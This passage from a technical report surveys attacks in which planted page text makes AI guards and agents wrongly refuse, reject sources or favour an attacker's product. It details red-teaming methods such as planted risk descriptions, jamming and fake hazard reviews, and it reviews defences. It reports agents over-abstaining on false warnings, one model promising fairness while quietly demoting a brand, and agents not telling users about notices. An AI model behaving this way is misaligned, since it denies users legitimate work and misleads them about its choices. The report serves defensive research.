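| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3 → 67.0 | 65.5 → 64.1 | 77.6 → 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 → 80.7 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 86.3 → 75.3 |
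| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 → 60.0 | 59.6 → 58.9 | 61.1 → 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 → 73.1 | 68.5 → 67.8 | 94.5 → 76.0 |

The filter lowered the average from 66.2% to 62.1%. For jamming, it lowered the average from 30.4% to 7.2%.

GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 helped to select them, so the attack was new to only seven of the nine models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were among the three most vulnerable models on every question set, and without them the average rate before filtering is about 63%. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents, the rate on Natural Questions fell from 76.3% to 60.2% for GPT-5.2, but the average for the seven models that were new to the attack hardly changed. GPT-5.2 may be especially sensitive to risks that it described itself, so its figures in the table are probably higher than an outsider would get with a different writer.

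The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a test on Natural Questions in which each of the nine models served in turn as the test model. On average, documents blocked about 71% of questions on the model that had helped to select them and 63% on the other eight. The lowest rate for any pair of different models was 42.3%. Documents selected with the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. By contrast, the odd texts from Zhang and colleagues lost a third of their effectiveness on the most similar guard and nearly all of it on GPT-4o.

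Some failures in the table happened because the search step never fetched the document. GPT-5.2's system fetched 82% of the documents on Natural Questions, 71% on MS-MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. When the document was fetched, GPT-5.2 failed to answer at least nine times out of ten on each set. This failure rate is more relevant to a comment on a popular page, which the agent may fetch anyway.

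A comment also sits beside useful text. Li and colleagues tested a similar situation by adding every document known to contain the right answer, and TabooRAG still blocked 53% to 78% of the Natural Questions, depending on the model. Telling the models to be more careful about safety raised the blocking rate for some and lowered it for others, but the average stayed at about 68%.

Other defences gave uneven results. Rewording the user's question reduced the rate for GPT-5.2 from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS-MARCO but barely affected it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A fake-news detector reduced it from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions and from 94.5% to 76.9% on HotpotQA, but had almost no effect on MS-MARCO. Asking a second model whether the retrieved documents supported a refusal had little effect, because the planted document gave a plausible reason for one.

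When Prompt-Guard screened every retrieved passage, not just new documents, the rate on MS-MARCO rose from 68.5% to 71.2%. The researchers explain that such a filter may wrongly remove harmless passages and leave the planted one, which would help the attacker.

Li and colleagues tailored each document to a single question. They did not test whether one text could block answers to many questions, which a comment on a popular page would have to do.

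### Whether safety training explains the transfer

If models share refusal criteria, the same documents should succeed or fail across many models. Li and colleagues counted how many of the nine models each document blocked. Write *C* for that count and *p*ₘ for the overall success rate on model *m*. If the models reacted independently, the variance of *C* would equal the sum of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ), so the ratio

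*R* = Var(*C*) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₉(1 − *p*₉)]

would be about 1. The measured ratio was 3.2, which means that some documents blocked most models while others blocked few.

Documents that succeeded on one developer's models also tended to succeed on other developers' models. The researchers left out one model, ranked documents by their success on models from other families, and checked the ranking against the left-out model's results. A document that succeeded on that model ranked above one that failed about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The words in the question and document were almost no help in predicting success. Documents that the search step never fetched would fail on every model, which could explain part of the overlap, but some overlap remained among fetched documents.

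This is strong evidence that the models share a weakness, but it does not show that safety training is the cause. Some documents may be more convincing than others, and some questions may have weaker evidence for the right answer. Either would make models with different safety training fail on the same cases.

Some more direct evidence comes from five open models, in which the planted documents shifted internal activity in a direction associated with refusing. Li and colleagues also examined 212 cases in which a model answered "I don't know", as the system's prompt instructed it to do when it found no answer. After they removed that instruction, 206 of the answers became explicit refusals. This suggests that the models did not just lack information, although a model that can no longer say "I don't know" must express uncertainty in some other way.

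A better test would compare each model with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Lee and Park ran a test of this kind, and AutoGuard's text still stopped a Llama model without that tendency. This shows that a text about risk can stop a model for reasons other than its safety training. The result may not apply to TabooRAG, because its documents, unlike AutoGuard's text, contain no instructions.

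### How triggers age

A planted text may stay on a page for years, but its trigger can quickly lose its effect as developers replace the models that read it. MutedRAG, for example, uses instructions to draw a model's attention to a dangerous request. On Natural Questions, it blocked 74.8% of questions with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, but only 5.6% with GPT-5.2.

Size alone does not explain the difference. Ministral-3-8B is about as large as Llama-3-8B but more than a year newer, and MutedRAG blocked only 8.7% of its questions. The attack blocked at most 20% of questions on each of the eight newer models. Llama-3-8B was the only old model in this comparison, but an earlier result also suggests that older models are more vulnerable. In the original study by Suo and colleagues, the attack blocked 25% of questions from the same set with GPT-4.

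Jamming has had more mixed results on newer models. It blocked 63.7% of the Natural Questions queries with Llama-3-8B and 21.5% with GPT-5.2, but on the other two question sets it worked better against Ministral-3-8B than against the older Llama. Li and colleagues ran the jamming search separately against each model, so these figures are for text made for the model being tested. Text made for an older model would probably work less well on a newer one.

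Risk descriptions may also become less effective as models are updated. When neither model had served as the test model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was harder to block than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, in all seven comparisons using documents by GPT-5.2, with differences of 3 to 21 percentage points. With documents by Qwen3-32B, the newer model was more vulnerable in three of the seven. TabooRAG still worked on every model tested, but no one has yet measured how well its documents work after another year of model updates.

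Zhang and colleagues developed their texts on Llama Guard 3 and tried them on older guards, which leaves a similar gap, because a planted text would have to work on newer ones. An old trigger may fail on a newer guard, but a new one may still work, since each version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger with new text than the version before it.

### Old attacks as triggers for guards

Text that no longer affects an assistant can still trigger its guard. Li and colleagues' study tested this by accident, because nobody designed MutedRAG to trigger Prompt-Guard. With Llama-3-8B, the Prompt-Guard filter reduced MutedRAG's success from 74.8% to 12.2% on Natural Questions, from 68.5% to 3.0% on MS-MARCO and from 68.4% to 16.8% on HotpotQA. It therefore caught about 75% to 96% of the documents that would otherwise have worked.

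Li and Liu found that Prompt-Guard flags a great deal of harmless text, so these catches do not prove that it identified the attack. But it let most TabooRAG documents through, so it was not rejecting everything. If Prompt-Guard screened a page first, a MutedRAG text in a comment might keep the user from getting the page even if the text had no effect on GPT-5.2. TabooRAG's text would work well for making the assistant refuse but poorly for triggering Prompt-Guard.

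Many current models notice the same obvious attacks. In the whole-page tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra missed about one attack in thirty on HTML pages and Claude Opus 5.5 about one in five. Even if they never missed the same attack, both must have caught at least

1 − 1/30 − 1/5 ≈ 77%

of the attacks. For these pages, an attacker with an undisguised injection would not have needed to know which of the two models was the guard. The attacks were not chosen to resemble comments on legitimate pages, however, so a stranger's comment might do better or worse.

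Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied another kind of text that transfers between guards. It imitates the structure of a guard's own safety analysis, so the guard keeps analysing instead of reaching a verdict. They developed the text on one open guard, TS-Guard-8B, and tested it on eight models instructed to act as guards. In one set of tests, it made the written reasoning 27.7 times as long for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22.1 times for Gemini 3 Flash and 20.6 times for GPT-4o mini. The best of six earlier methods made Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning only 1.2 times as long.

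Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the guard's task. Guards tend to treat an unrelated puzzle as material to inspect, but extra steps in a safety analysis as part of their own work. More capable models sometimes reasoned for even longer because they followed those steps more faithfully. Reasoning may protect a guard from meaningless text, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, but it can make the guard more vulnerable to text that makes sense.

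These experiments measured reasoning length and delay, not false flags. The delay could still lead the system to reject a legitimate source, because an operator who limits the guard's reasoning has to decide what happens to a page when the guard reaches that limit. If the system lets the page through, a real attack may reach the agent. If it rejects the page, the user may lose a legitimate source that the guard never flagged.

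### How far each kind of trigger carries

The table compares the three kinds of trigger with the most evidence. The percentages measure different outcomes, so they show how much less effective each kind is on other models, but not which kind is most effective.

| Kind of trigger | What it affects | On other models | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved string | A vendor's own safety rule | Worked on Claude models covered by the rule; other vendors' models have no reason to react | Worked until Anthropic patched it, apparently by May 2026 |
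| Odd word sequence | A guard's verdict or a chat model's refusal | From 98.8% on Llama Guard 3 to between 0.7% and 65.8% on four other models | Unmeasured on newer guards |
| Plausible description of risk | An assistant's willingness to answer | From about 71% on the test model to 63% on others | Works up to GPT-5.2, with mixed signs of decline |

A reserved string doesn't need to be adapted to the page or the question, but the vendor can disable it everywhere at once. An odd word sequence depends on details of one model's training that another guard may not share. A description of risk transfers best because it relies on concepts that many developers teach their models, but it has to fit the question and persuade the model.

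None of these transfer studies placed the same text inside long, legitimate pages and compared the verdicts of several current commercial guards. Zhang and colleagues used short requests, Li and colleagues used separate documents, and Zhou and colleagues used general models as guards. Results for short requests could overstate how well triggers transfer to long pages, partly because guards that split pages into chunks may divide the same page at different points.

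Researchers could measure how often triggers transfer between guards by adding the same comment to a fixed set of pages and running every guard on each page with and without it. For guards *A* and *B*, the most useful figure would be the share of pages *A* rejects only with the comment that *B* also rejects only with the comment. Repeating the test after each guard update would also show how long a planted comment stays effective.

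## What the agent does once a source is flagged

An agent can respond to a flagged source by stopping, answering without it, or replacing it with another. If it stops, the user gets no answer, which helps only an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. If it answers without the source, the attacker has kept the page out of the answer but hasn't promoted anything. An attacker with a product to sell needs the agent to switch to an alternative, and the product has to be among the remaining alternatives.

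No published experiment appears to have recorded what an agent does after a guard rejects a page because of planted text. The closest experiments put a false warning or an instruction in text that the agent itself reads. They measure how the agent judges that text, which may differ from how it responds to a guard's verdict.

### When a block ends the task

Whether an agent looks for an alternative depends partly on what it receives after a block. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guard returns a short explanation, and the agent then proposes a different action from the same point in the task.

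Other false alarms simply end the task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of harmless tasks. A guard that wrongly flagged 26.76% of harmless cases lowered this to 45.15%. When the same guard could also see a camera image, it wrongly flagged 18.12%, and the agent completed 50.67%. If every false alarm ended a task, and false alarms were equally common on tasks the agent could and couldn't do, completion would be

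61.87% × (1 − 0.2676) ≈ 45.3% and 61.87% × (1 − 0.1812) ≈ 50.7%,

almost exactly the measured values. These agents apparently never recovered from a false alarm, though an agent with one instruction to carry out has fewer alternatives than one with a page of search results.

Coding agents recover more often. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that three reviewers classified 300 runs of a coding agent with a guard. In 55 of them (18%), the agent could have finished harmless work but didn't.

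The same guard can also stop some agents far more often than others. In tests by Sun and colleagues, with hostile instructions hidden in tool responses, the yes-or-no guard led Qwen3-32B to refuse in 94.6% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 87.4%, Kimi 2.5 in 37.3% and GPT-5.1 in 5.5%. The agents rank in the same order by how often attacks succeeded without a guard, at 99.5%, 88.7%, 60.2% and 27.4%. The guard checks the agent's plans, so it probably found less to flag when the agent ignored the hostile text. A guard that screens pages before the agent reads them would give the same result whether or not the agent would have followed the text.

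Agents sometimes also stop because an operator asks them to in a notice. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a login notice that a server's operator can use to ask AI agents to withdraw. The agents had to check free disk space, a harmless task for which they had valid credentials. When they received the notice, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 75% of trials. An open Llama model mostly failed to engage with it.

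A planted comment usually reaches an agent in the middle of a task, inside a tool's response, where notices were less effective. When a request to halt arrived with a command's output, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped or mentioned it in 20 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in a later test with the same set-up. A model that readily stops for a notice at the start of a task may therefore ignore similar text in a tool's response. Agents also never told the user about a milder, advisory notice in 100 trials, so a user may not learn that a notice affected the work.

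### False warnings in unverified text

An outsider can make an agent withhold a legitimate action by inventing a reason to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added false warnings to tasks from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The warnings were notices of an urgent compliance hold on a document or record. They appeared only in text that an outsider could have written, and they were labeled as unverified. The official records still allowed the action, so the agent should have carried out the task, after a check if necessary.

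Xiao ran each of 51 tasks with and without the warning. The measure is over-abstention, which means withholding a legitimate action because of an unfounded warning. For *n* pairs of tasks, the rate is

(pairs in which the agent completes the clean task but fails the one with the warning) / *n*.

Each model ran once with its normal prompt and once with a "caution-first" prompt, which told it to look for any sign of risk and stop if it found one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

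| Model | Over-abstention, normal prompt | Over-abstention, caution-first prompt | Clean tasks completed, normal → caution-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% (12–35) | 64.7% (51–76) | 98% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% (17–41) | 41.2% (29–55) | 88% → 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (4–21) | 86.3% (74–93) | 96% → 96% |

Gemini 3 Flash resisted the false warnings best under its normal prompt and worst under the cautious one. Its performance on clean tasks did not change, so an operator who tested the cautious prompt only on those tasks would have seen no problem.

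GPT-5.4's over-abstention rate rose less partly because the cautious prompt also made the model fail more clean tasks, and a task it fails when clean can't count as over-abstention. Among the tasks it completed when clean, the rate rose from about 31% to 58%. But each task ran only once per condition, so some failures counted as over-abstention may be ordinary mistakes.

The cautious prompt nearly guaranteed this result by instructing the agent to stop at any warning it found. The experiment is therefore better evidence about such prompts than about excessive caution in the models. But operators do write instructions like this, and each one gives some control over the agent to strangers who can post a warning. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the file's own record listed it as approved with no restrictions, but still followed the warning.

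Xiao found a similar pattern in a closer look at 16 publishing tasks. Over-abstention rose from 25% to 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 12% to 50% for Gemini 3 Flash, but stayed at 44% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also judged whether agents had completed tasks, which could have affected its own scores.

Another test compared two descriptions of a legal hold on a document. This time the restriction was genuine within the task, so the agent should have held back in both versions. One version used warning language, while the other stated only the facts of the court case. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks with the warning language and in none with the facts. GPT-5.4 held back in 95% of runs with the warning language and 48% with the facts, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%.

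With seven tasks, only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. In seven publishing tasks, the difference disappeared for DeepSeek, remained at 43 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and reversed for Gemini, none of which was significant. The warning version also contained explicit prohibitions, so the models may have been obeying those rather than reacting to the alarming words. The evidence that agents react to such words is therefore much weaker than the evidence that guard models do.

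Models can also recognise a false warning. In ClawTrap's *Iframe Injection* demonstration, an attacker who controls a browser agent's connection inserts a fake security alert into the real Google home page. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 identified the alert as suspicious, while the small GPT-5-nano did not mention a problem. The agents only had to describe the page, not act on it or choose another source.

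Xiao's agents also had no competing document to use instead. In the published example, the agent told the user about the hold and asked for permission to proceed, so the user could have overridden the hold. Such false warnings can delay or prevent work, but the study does not show that they can steer an agent towards something else.

### Invented hazards in reviews

*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent chooses between rival companies. The attacker posts ordinary-looking reviews that accuse established companies of endangering customers and recommend another listing as the safer choice. The reviews contain no instructions to the agent, which reads them along with the genuine ones and makes its own choice.

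The tests covered ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, with 50 queries for each. The agent received one page of reviews and listings, and a quarter of the reviews were the attacker's. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's fictitious company as its main or only choice.

Agents chose the fictitious company for 60.4% of queries when the planted reviews described invented hazards. When the reviews instead accused the same companies of unethical conduct, the rate was 8.2%, about the same as for reviews that only praised the fictitious company (6.8%). With nothing planted, it was 0.7%. The comparison between hazards and misconduct covered four models, while the tests with only praise and with nothing planted covered three.

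Zendel and colleagues also tried invented endorsements from official bodies and invented comparisons in which a customer explains in detail why the attacker's company is better. The table shows how often each kind of review succeeded.

| Model | Invented hazard | Invented comparison | Invented endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
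| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Zendel and colleagues conclude that the safety framing drives the agent's choice. That fits the comparison with misconduct complaints, but on four of the six models in the table, a detailed comparison that mentioned no hazard worked best. Mentioning a hazard was clearly the most effective only against Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted the other two kinds of text almost completely.

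Hazards changed how the agents decided. In 97% to 99% of the successful hazard attacks on four models, and 70% to 75% on the other two, the agent ruled out a legitimate company and then chose from what was left. The agent did this in at most 28% of successful comparison attacks. A planted trigger is also meant to make an agent reject one option and move to another. However, these percentages depend on a language model's labels for how the agent reached its choice, which agreed only moderately with a human reviewer's.

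A few planted reviews were usually enough. On a page with 120 reviews of jeep tours, four planted reviews (3.3%) succeeded 74% of the time, and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. This test used only two models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was close to 100% throughout, while Grok 4.3 rose from 52% with four planted reviews to 64% with 32. Moving the planted reviews from the top of the page to the middle or bottom lowered the success rate by at most 9.8 percentage points.

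The attack succeeded less often when the search could also return clean pages. In a test with taxi drivers and jeep tours, the system searched nine or ten pages, two of which contained planted reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered from the results. With keyword search, the attack succeeded on 30% to 57% of queries, depending on how many pages the system fetched. With semantic search, which rarely ranked the planted pages near the top, it succeeded on 1% of queries when the system fetched one or three pages and 31% when it fetched five. Once the system had fetched a planted page, the attack succeeded 49% to 66% of the time in the settings with enough such cases to measure, compared with 98% when the model received only the planted page.

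Commercial browser agents were also vulnerable. Zendel and colleagues put a page of fictitious companies on their own website and tested four agents against guard-triggering text and an ordinary prompt injection, asking each agent for a recommendation 20 times per attack. When the page contained guard-triggering text, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's company every time, Perplexity's Comet 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20% of the time. The ordinary injection also succeeded every time on Brave, but only 20% of the time on Edge and never on Comet or Codex.

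These attacks work through the agent's own judgement and depend on guards not flagging them. ProtectAI's guard let through all of the hazard reviews, and Lakera Guard let through 78%. ProtectAI's guard flagged 46% of the ordinary injections and Lakera Guard flagged 84%, and each of those flags is a success for an attacker who wants the page rejected.

An attacker also can't simply combine the two methods in one comment. A hazard review recommends the attacker's company on the same page that discredits its rivals, so if a guard rejects that page, the agent loses the recommendation too. The attacker's product then has to appear in another source. The 60.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would choose the attacker's product after a guard had removed a rival's page.

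### An instruction that hurts the brand it promotes

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) may have come closest to measuring the attack this report describes, although the planted text was meant to help a brand and no guard was involved. Paeng gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. Four documents were about Edifier, a little-known brand, and one of these contained an instruction to recommend it. In the strongest version, that document was also about three times as long and contained extra promotional claims. The table shows how often Edifier's earbuds made the top two.

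| Model | Nothing planted | Instruction only | Instruction and promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |

The instruction backfired on the two larger Claude models and worked as intended on GPT-4o mini. Three GPT-5 models also recommended Edifier more often when the document contained the instruction and was longer. Paeng attributes the difference to safety training, but the models differ in many other ways. Even within the Claude family, the design can't separate the effects of model size and training.

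None of the Claude models refused to answer, though the required format, a ranking of two products, left little room for a refusal. They put other brands in the top two without explaining the change. In one variant, the model had to check each document for injections before ranking the products. Opus found the injection in every trial and promised in 96% of them to treat Edifier fairly, so a user who read the promise would have had no reason to suspect the ranking. Yet it put Edifier in the top two in only 4% of trials, compared with 72% under a different prompt that also asked for reasoning, with no injection in the documents.

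Paeng also replaced the affected document with a review of Sennheiser earbuds, which left Edifier with three documents. Edifier then made the top two in 28% of trials with Opus and 8% with Sonnet. A guard that discarded the document would have had much the same effect, so these figures give a rough idea of what a brand loses when a guard drops one of its four sources.

For Opus, leaving the injected document in place hurt Edifier more than removing it, because the model stopped recommending the brand even though three unaltered documents still supported it. A guard that dropped the document would therefore have left Edifier better off than no guard. Opus recommended the brand in 28% of trials with the document removed, against 8% when the document stayed in with only the instruction added. For Sonnet, both rates were 8%, and only the version with promotional text did worse than removal, by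 three trials out of 50.

Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand. When the injection was in a document about Apple's earbuds, Opus recommended Apple in 42% of trials, down from 76%. Edifier's share did not change significantly, so the model evidently didn't distrust the whole collection. Opus's drop for Samsung was not statistically significant, and neither were Sonnet's results for Apple and Samsung.

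The places that Edifier lost went mostly to the best-known brands. In the 50 trials in which Opus never recommended Edifier, Apple made the top two 43 times (up from 38 without the planted text), Samsung 28 times (up from 17) and Sony 16 times. In the test with the document removed, the Sennheiser earbuds whose review replaced it never made the top two on either model. Nobody had written that review to win recommendations, but the result suggests that an unknown product gains little when a rival's page disappears. A market leader may gain without planting anything to promote itself.

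Paeng points out that a competitor could exploit the effect by placing an injection in another brand's documents, but did not test this with text posted by an outsider. The models received all 40 documents at once, with no search step, and the injection was part of an otherwise normal review. An agent might treat a stranger's comment below a product page as weaker evidence about the brand than the page's own text, or it might not distinguish between the two.

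The attacker would also risk helping the competitor. Suppose that a share *q* of agents respond like Opus, on which the instruction lowered Edifier's rate by 46 percentage points, and the rest respond like GPT-4o mini, on which it raised the rate by 23. The average change is

−46*q* + 23(1 − *q*),

which is negative only if *q* is greater than one third. An attacker who doesn't know which models visit the page can't tell whether the text will hurt the rival or advertise it.

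### Whether a guard's warning acts like a planted one

Some guards, such as Claude Code's probe, add a warning to a suspicious page and still pass it on. The agent then reads both the planted text and the guard's comment on it. Xiao and Paeng's results suggest that this could make an agent abandon the page. Unlike the warnings in their work, a guard's warning comes from the operator's own software, so the agent has better reason to trust it.

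Studies of guard feedback suggest that agents often respond to a warning by doing something different, whether or not the new action is better. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that predict the consequences of an action. In one set-up, agents doing digital office tasks could ask for a prediction before deciding what to do. After receiving one, they changed their proposed action in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was only 0% to 20%. Agents may also revise their plans without advice, so the predictions may not have caused all of these changes.

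In another set-up, the guard could block actions, and the researchers replaced its explanations with irrelevant text but kept its verdicts the same. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, this raised the safety score by 3.5 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, and lowered the task-completion score by 10.5. Much of the guard's safety benefit evidently came from blocking actions rather than explaining why. Losing the explanation mainly made it harder for the agent to find another way to finish the task.

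Zhao and colleagues then reversed the verdicts, so that the guard approved actions it considered risky and objected to those it considered safe. The completion score fell from 82.4 under normal feedback to 13.7, while the safety score rose to 90.1. An agent that does little breaks few rules, so an operator looking only at the safety score would have preferred the guard with the reversed verdicts. The fall in completion shows the damage that false blocks can do, but not whether a false warning alone would persuade the agent, because the reversed verdicts also controlled which actions could run.

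*ToolSafe* (2026) reports that when its guard flagged a tool call and added feedback to the agent's context, the agent's next words became less predictable. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agent was exploring other options. Fuller feedback also made the agent safer and more useful. Exploring other options is desirable when the flagged action is dangerous, but if an outsider caused the flag, it may lead the agent to the outsider's product.

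Where the warning appears can also affect whether the agent mentions it. Munirathinam put the same request to halt either in a command's output or directly in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it when it was in the output and always mentioned it when it was in the conversation, but they carried on with the task in both cases. An agent may therefore pay more attention to a guard's warning in the conversation than to a planted comment, but it won't necessarily stop.

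### A worked chain

The following figures are invented and serve only to show how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the ones before it did:

- 0.5 that the planted text is still on the page when the agent visits
- 0.6 that the text is in the part of the page that the system fetches
- 0.8 that the guard flags it and the system drops the whole page
- 0.5 that the agent then chooses the attacker's option

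Together they give

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

If the agent visits the page in 1,000 tasks, it would lose the page in 240 of them and choose the attacker's option in 120 of those 240. It might have chosen that option in some of these tasks even with the page intact. If it would have done so in 20% of the 240 tasks, or 48, the attack changes the choice in 120 − 48 = 72 of the 1,000 tasks, or 7.2%.

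The last figure in the chain, 0.5, is probably the hardest to estimate and depends most on who the attacker is. It applies when the attacker's option is present and competitive. If the attacker's product is as obscure as Edifier, and the agent chooses it only 2% of the time after losing the rival's page, the result falls from 12% to about 0.5%.

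## Defences and what they cost

In the worked chain, the attack's chance of success is the product of four probabilities, so halving any one of them halves that chance. A defender can therefore work on whichever link is easiest to weaken. Site owners control the first link, and agent operators control most of the others. But every defence lets some attacks through, keeps useful text from the agent or takes up somebody's time.

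No published study appears to have tested a defence against outsiders planting text on a legitimate page so that AI agents reject the page. The evidence comes from defences against related problems, mainly prompt injection, false warnings and fake reviews.

### Stopping the text at the site

A site owner can run a guard on new comments and hold any it flags for a moderator to review. The owner's guard will usually catch an obvious injection, but reviewing flagged comments takes moderators' time and delays publication. If a site gets 1,000 comments a day and the guard wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, moderators have to clear about 20 of them daily. On a programming forum, where instruction-like text is normal, the number could be several times higher. The owner also doesn't know which guards visiting agents use, so a comment that passes the owner's guard may still trigger another.

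Zendel and colleagues cite research on Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour was a much better guide than their language to which reviews the site had filtered out. Some detectors also look for groups of accounts that review the same items within a short period. These methods work against campaigns, which leave a pattern across many posts, but a planted trigger may need only one comment from one account. A platform could hold back every new account's first post, but this would also delay genuine newcomers.

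Owners have little reason to do any of this while they can't see what they are losing. Operators could help by reporting flagged comments to the site, since deleting a comment removes it for every agent that visits the live page.

### Fetching less user-written text

An agent can also use interfaces that omit free text. Xiao had to leave out 12 of 63 task pairs because their tools discarded the free text that would have carried the false warning. One of these tools, used for retail orders, had no field for such text.

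The agent also loses everything else that people write in free text. For example, a shopper can't learn from a price and an average rating that a shoe runs small. An agent that reads documentation usually loses little by skipping the comments, although a comment sometimes contains the only known fix for a bug. A forum thread consists entirely of user-written text, so this defence would leave the agent nothing to read.

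### Hardening the guard

A more robust guard would ignore meaningless word sequences and still catch real attacks. In their study of deliberate false alarms, Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against the texts they had added to the end of safe requests. One randomly alters the input before the guard processes it, because a finely tuned text may stop working when its wording changes. The other uses an automated search to find a protective text that counteracts the attacker's, then adds it to the prompt.

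Both methods made the attack less successful, though the paper's wording ("to at least 40%") leaves it unclear by how much. With these defences, the guards detected less than 30% of unsafe content, and they wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe content even without an attack. If such a guard screened 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, it would miss more than 35 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag more than 95 of the safe ones. Both methods come from research on jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to get harmful requests past a guard, so their designers were trying to keep guards from missing harmful requests rather than wrongly flagging safe ones.

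Training a guard against over-defence has smaller drawbacks, but it is aimed at accidental false alarms. An outsider may have planted an undisguised injection, and the training should not make the guard let that through.

An operator could also reject a page only when two guards agree. If Llama Guard 3 and the first Llama Guard had to agree, the texts that Zhang and colleagues developed on Llama Guard 3 would have caused at most 27.8% of the safe requests to be rejected. But such a system misses every attack that either guard misses. The whole-page tests described earlier imply that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together would miss between 20% and 23% of the attacks on HTML pages. An obvious injection would still trigger both models most of the time, so this defence helps mainly against text that depends on the quirks of one guard.

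### Judging passages instead of pages

The most direct remedy accepts that the guard was right about the comment and changes what happens next. The software removes the flagged passage, and the guard checks the rest of the page again. If *x* is the page and *S* is the set of flagged passages, the agent receives *x* without *S* whenever

*f*(*x* without *S*) = 0.

In the library example, the coding agent would get the documentation without the stranger's comment. If the page still fails the guard check, rejecting it is better justified. This defence requires another guard check, and the software may remove useful text along with the planted passage.

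How much text a defence removes depends on the method. *CommandSans* (2025) deletes only the tokens it labels as part of an instruction to an AI system. In one of its training examples, an email contains numbered steps for the human recipient and a note to the recipient's AI assistant, and only the note is deleted. *PARSE* (2026), a defence for professional documents, hypothesises that such a method might wrongly delete legal or financial wording, such as "shall" in a contract. It also notes that tests of *CommandSans* on five benchmarks found no significant loss of usefulness.

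The position of the planted text matters more in *SPILLWAY* (2026), which uses fixed rules. When a passage addresses the agent about its task, the software replaces everything from that passage to the end of the tool's response with a placeholder. If the passage is in a comment below an article, the agent would therefore lose only the comments from that point on. Someone who can edit a wiki could put the same text in the first paragraph and remove nearly the whole article.

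Broader filtering rules remove more legitimate text. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to delete every command, recommendation and prohibition from tool descriptions, so a warning against using a tool on live data would be lost. The same rules would strip the installation steps from a library's documentation, though *VIGIL* doesn't apply them to web pages. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares each sentence with the user's request. As published, its algorithm picks out the most suspicious sentence even when none passes the threshold, so a clean page would apparently lose at least one sentence.

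#### Attacks spread over several passages

A guard that judges each comment separately can miss an attack spread over several comments. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack with reviews of 30 products. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three consecutive planted ones that together formed one injection. Depending on the wording, the injection made a model describe 30% or 57% of the products as poor quality.

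A standard detector that judged each review separately missed 69% of the planted reviews with one wording and 82% with the other. It also flagged 60% and 19% of the genuine ones. After the researchers trained the detector on fragments of instructions, it missed fewer planted reviews (32% and 64%) but flagged 44% and 68% of the genuine ones. An agent using it would have lost many genuine reviews and still read some of the planted ones.

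PromptLocate applies the same retrained detector to the reviews cumulatively. It finds the earliest point at which the text so far looks like an attack, sets aside the review containing that point, and repeats the search until the remaining text passes. A further step looks for planted material that contains no instruction. The method missed 2% to 4% of the planted reviews and flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. Because every review belongs to an account, the platform can also trace who posted the attack.

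#### Long pages

Ten reviews are much easier to search than a long page. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on long texts from six datasets. DataSentinel, on which PromptLocate is based, and AttentionTracker both flagged every clean text. Meta's PromptGuard flagged no clean text but missed 50% to 99% of the attacks, depending on the dataset. A method that relies on such a detector either removes good text from clean pages or leaves the attack in place.

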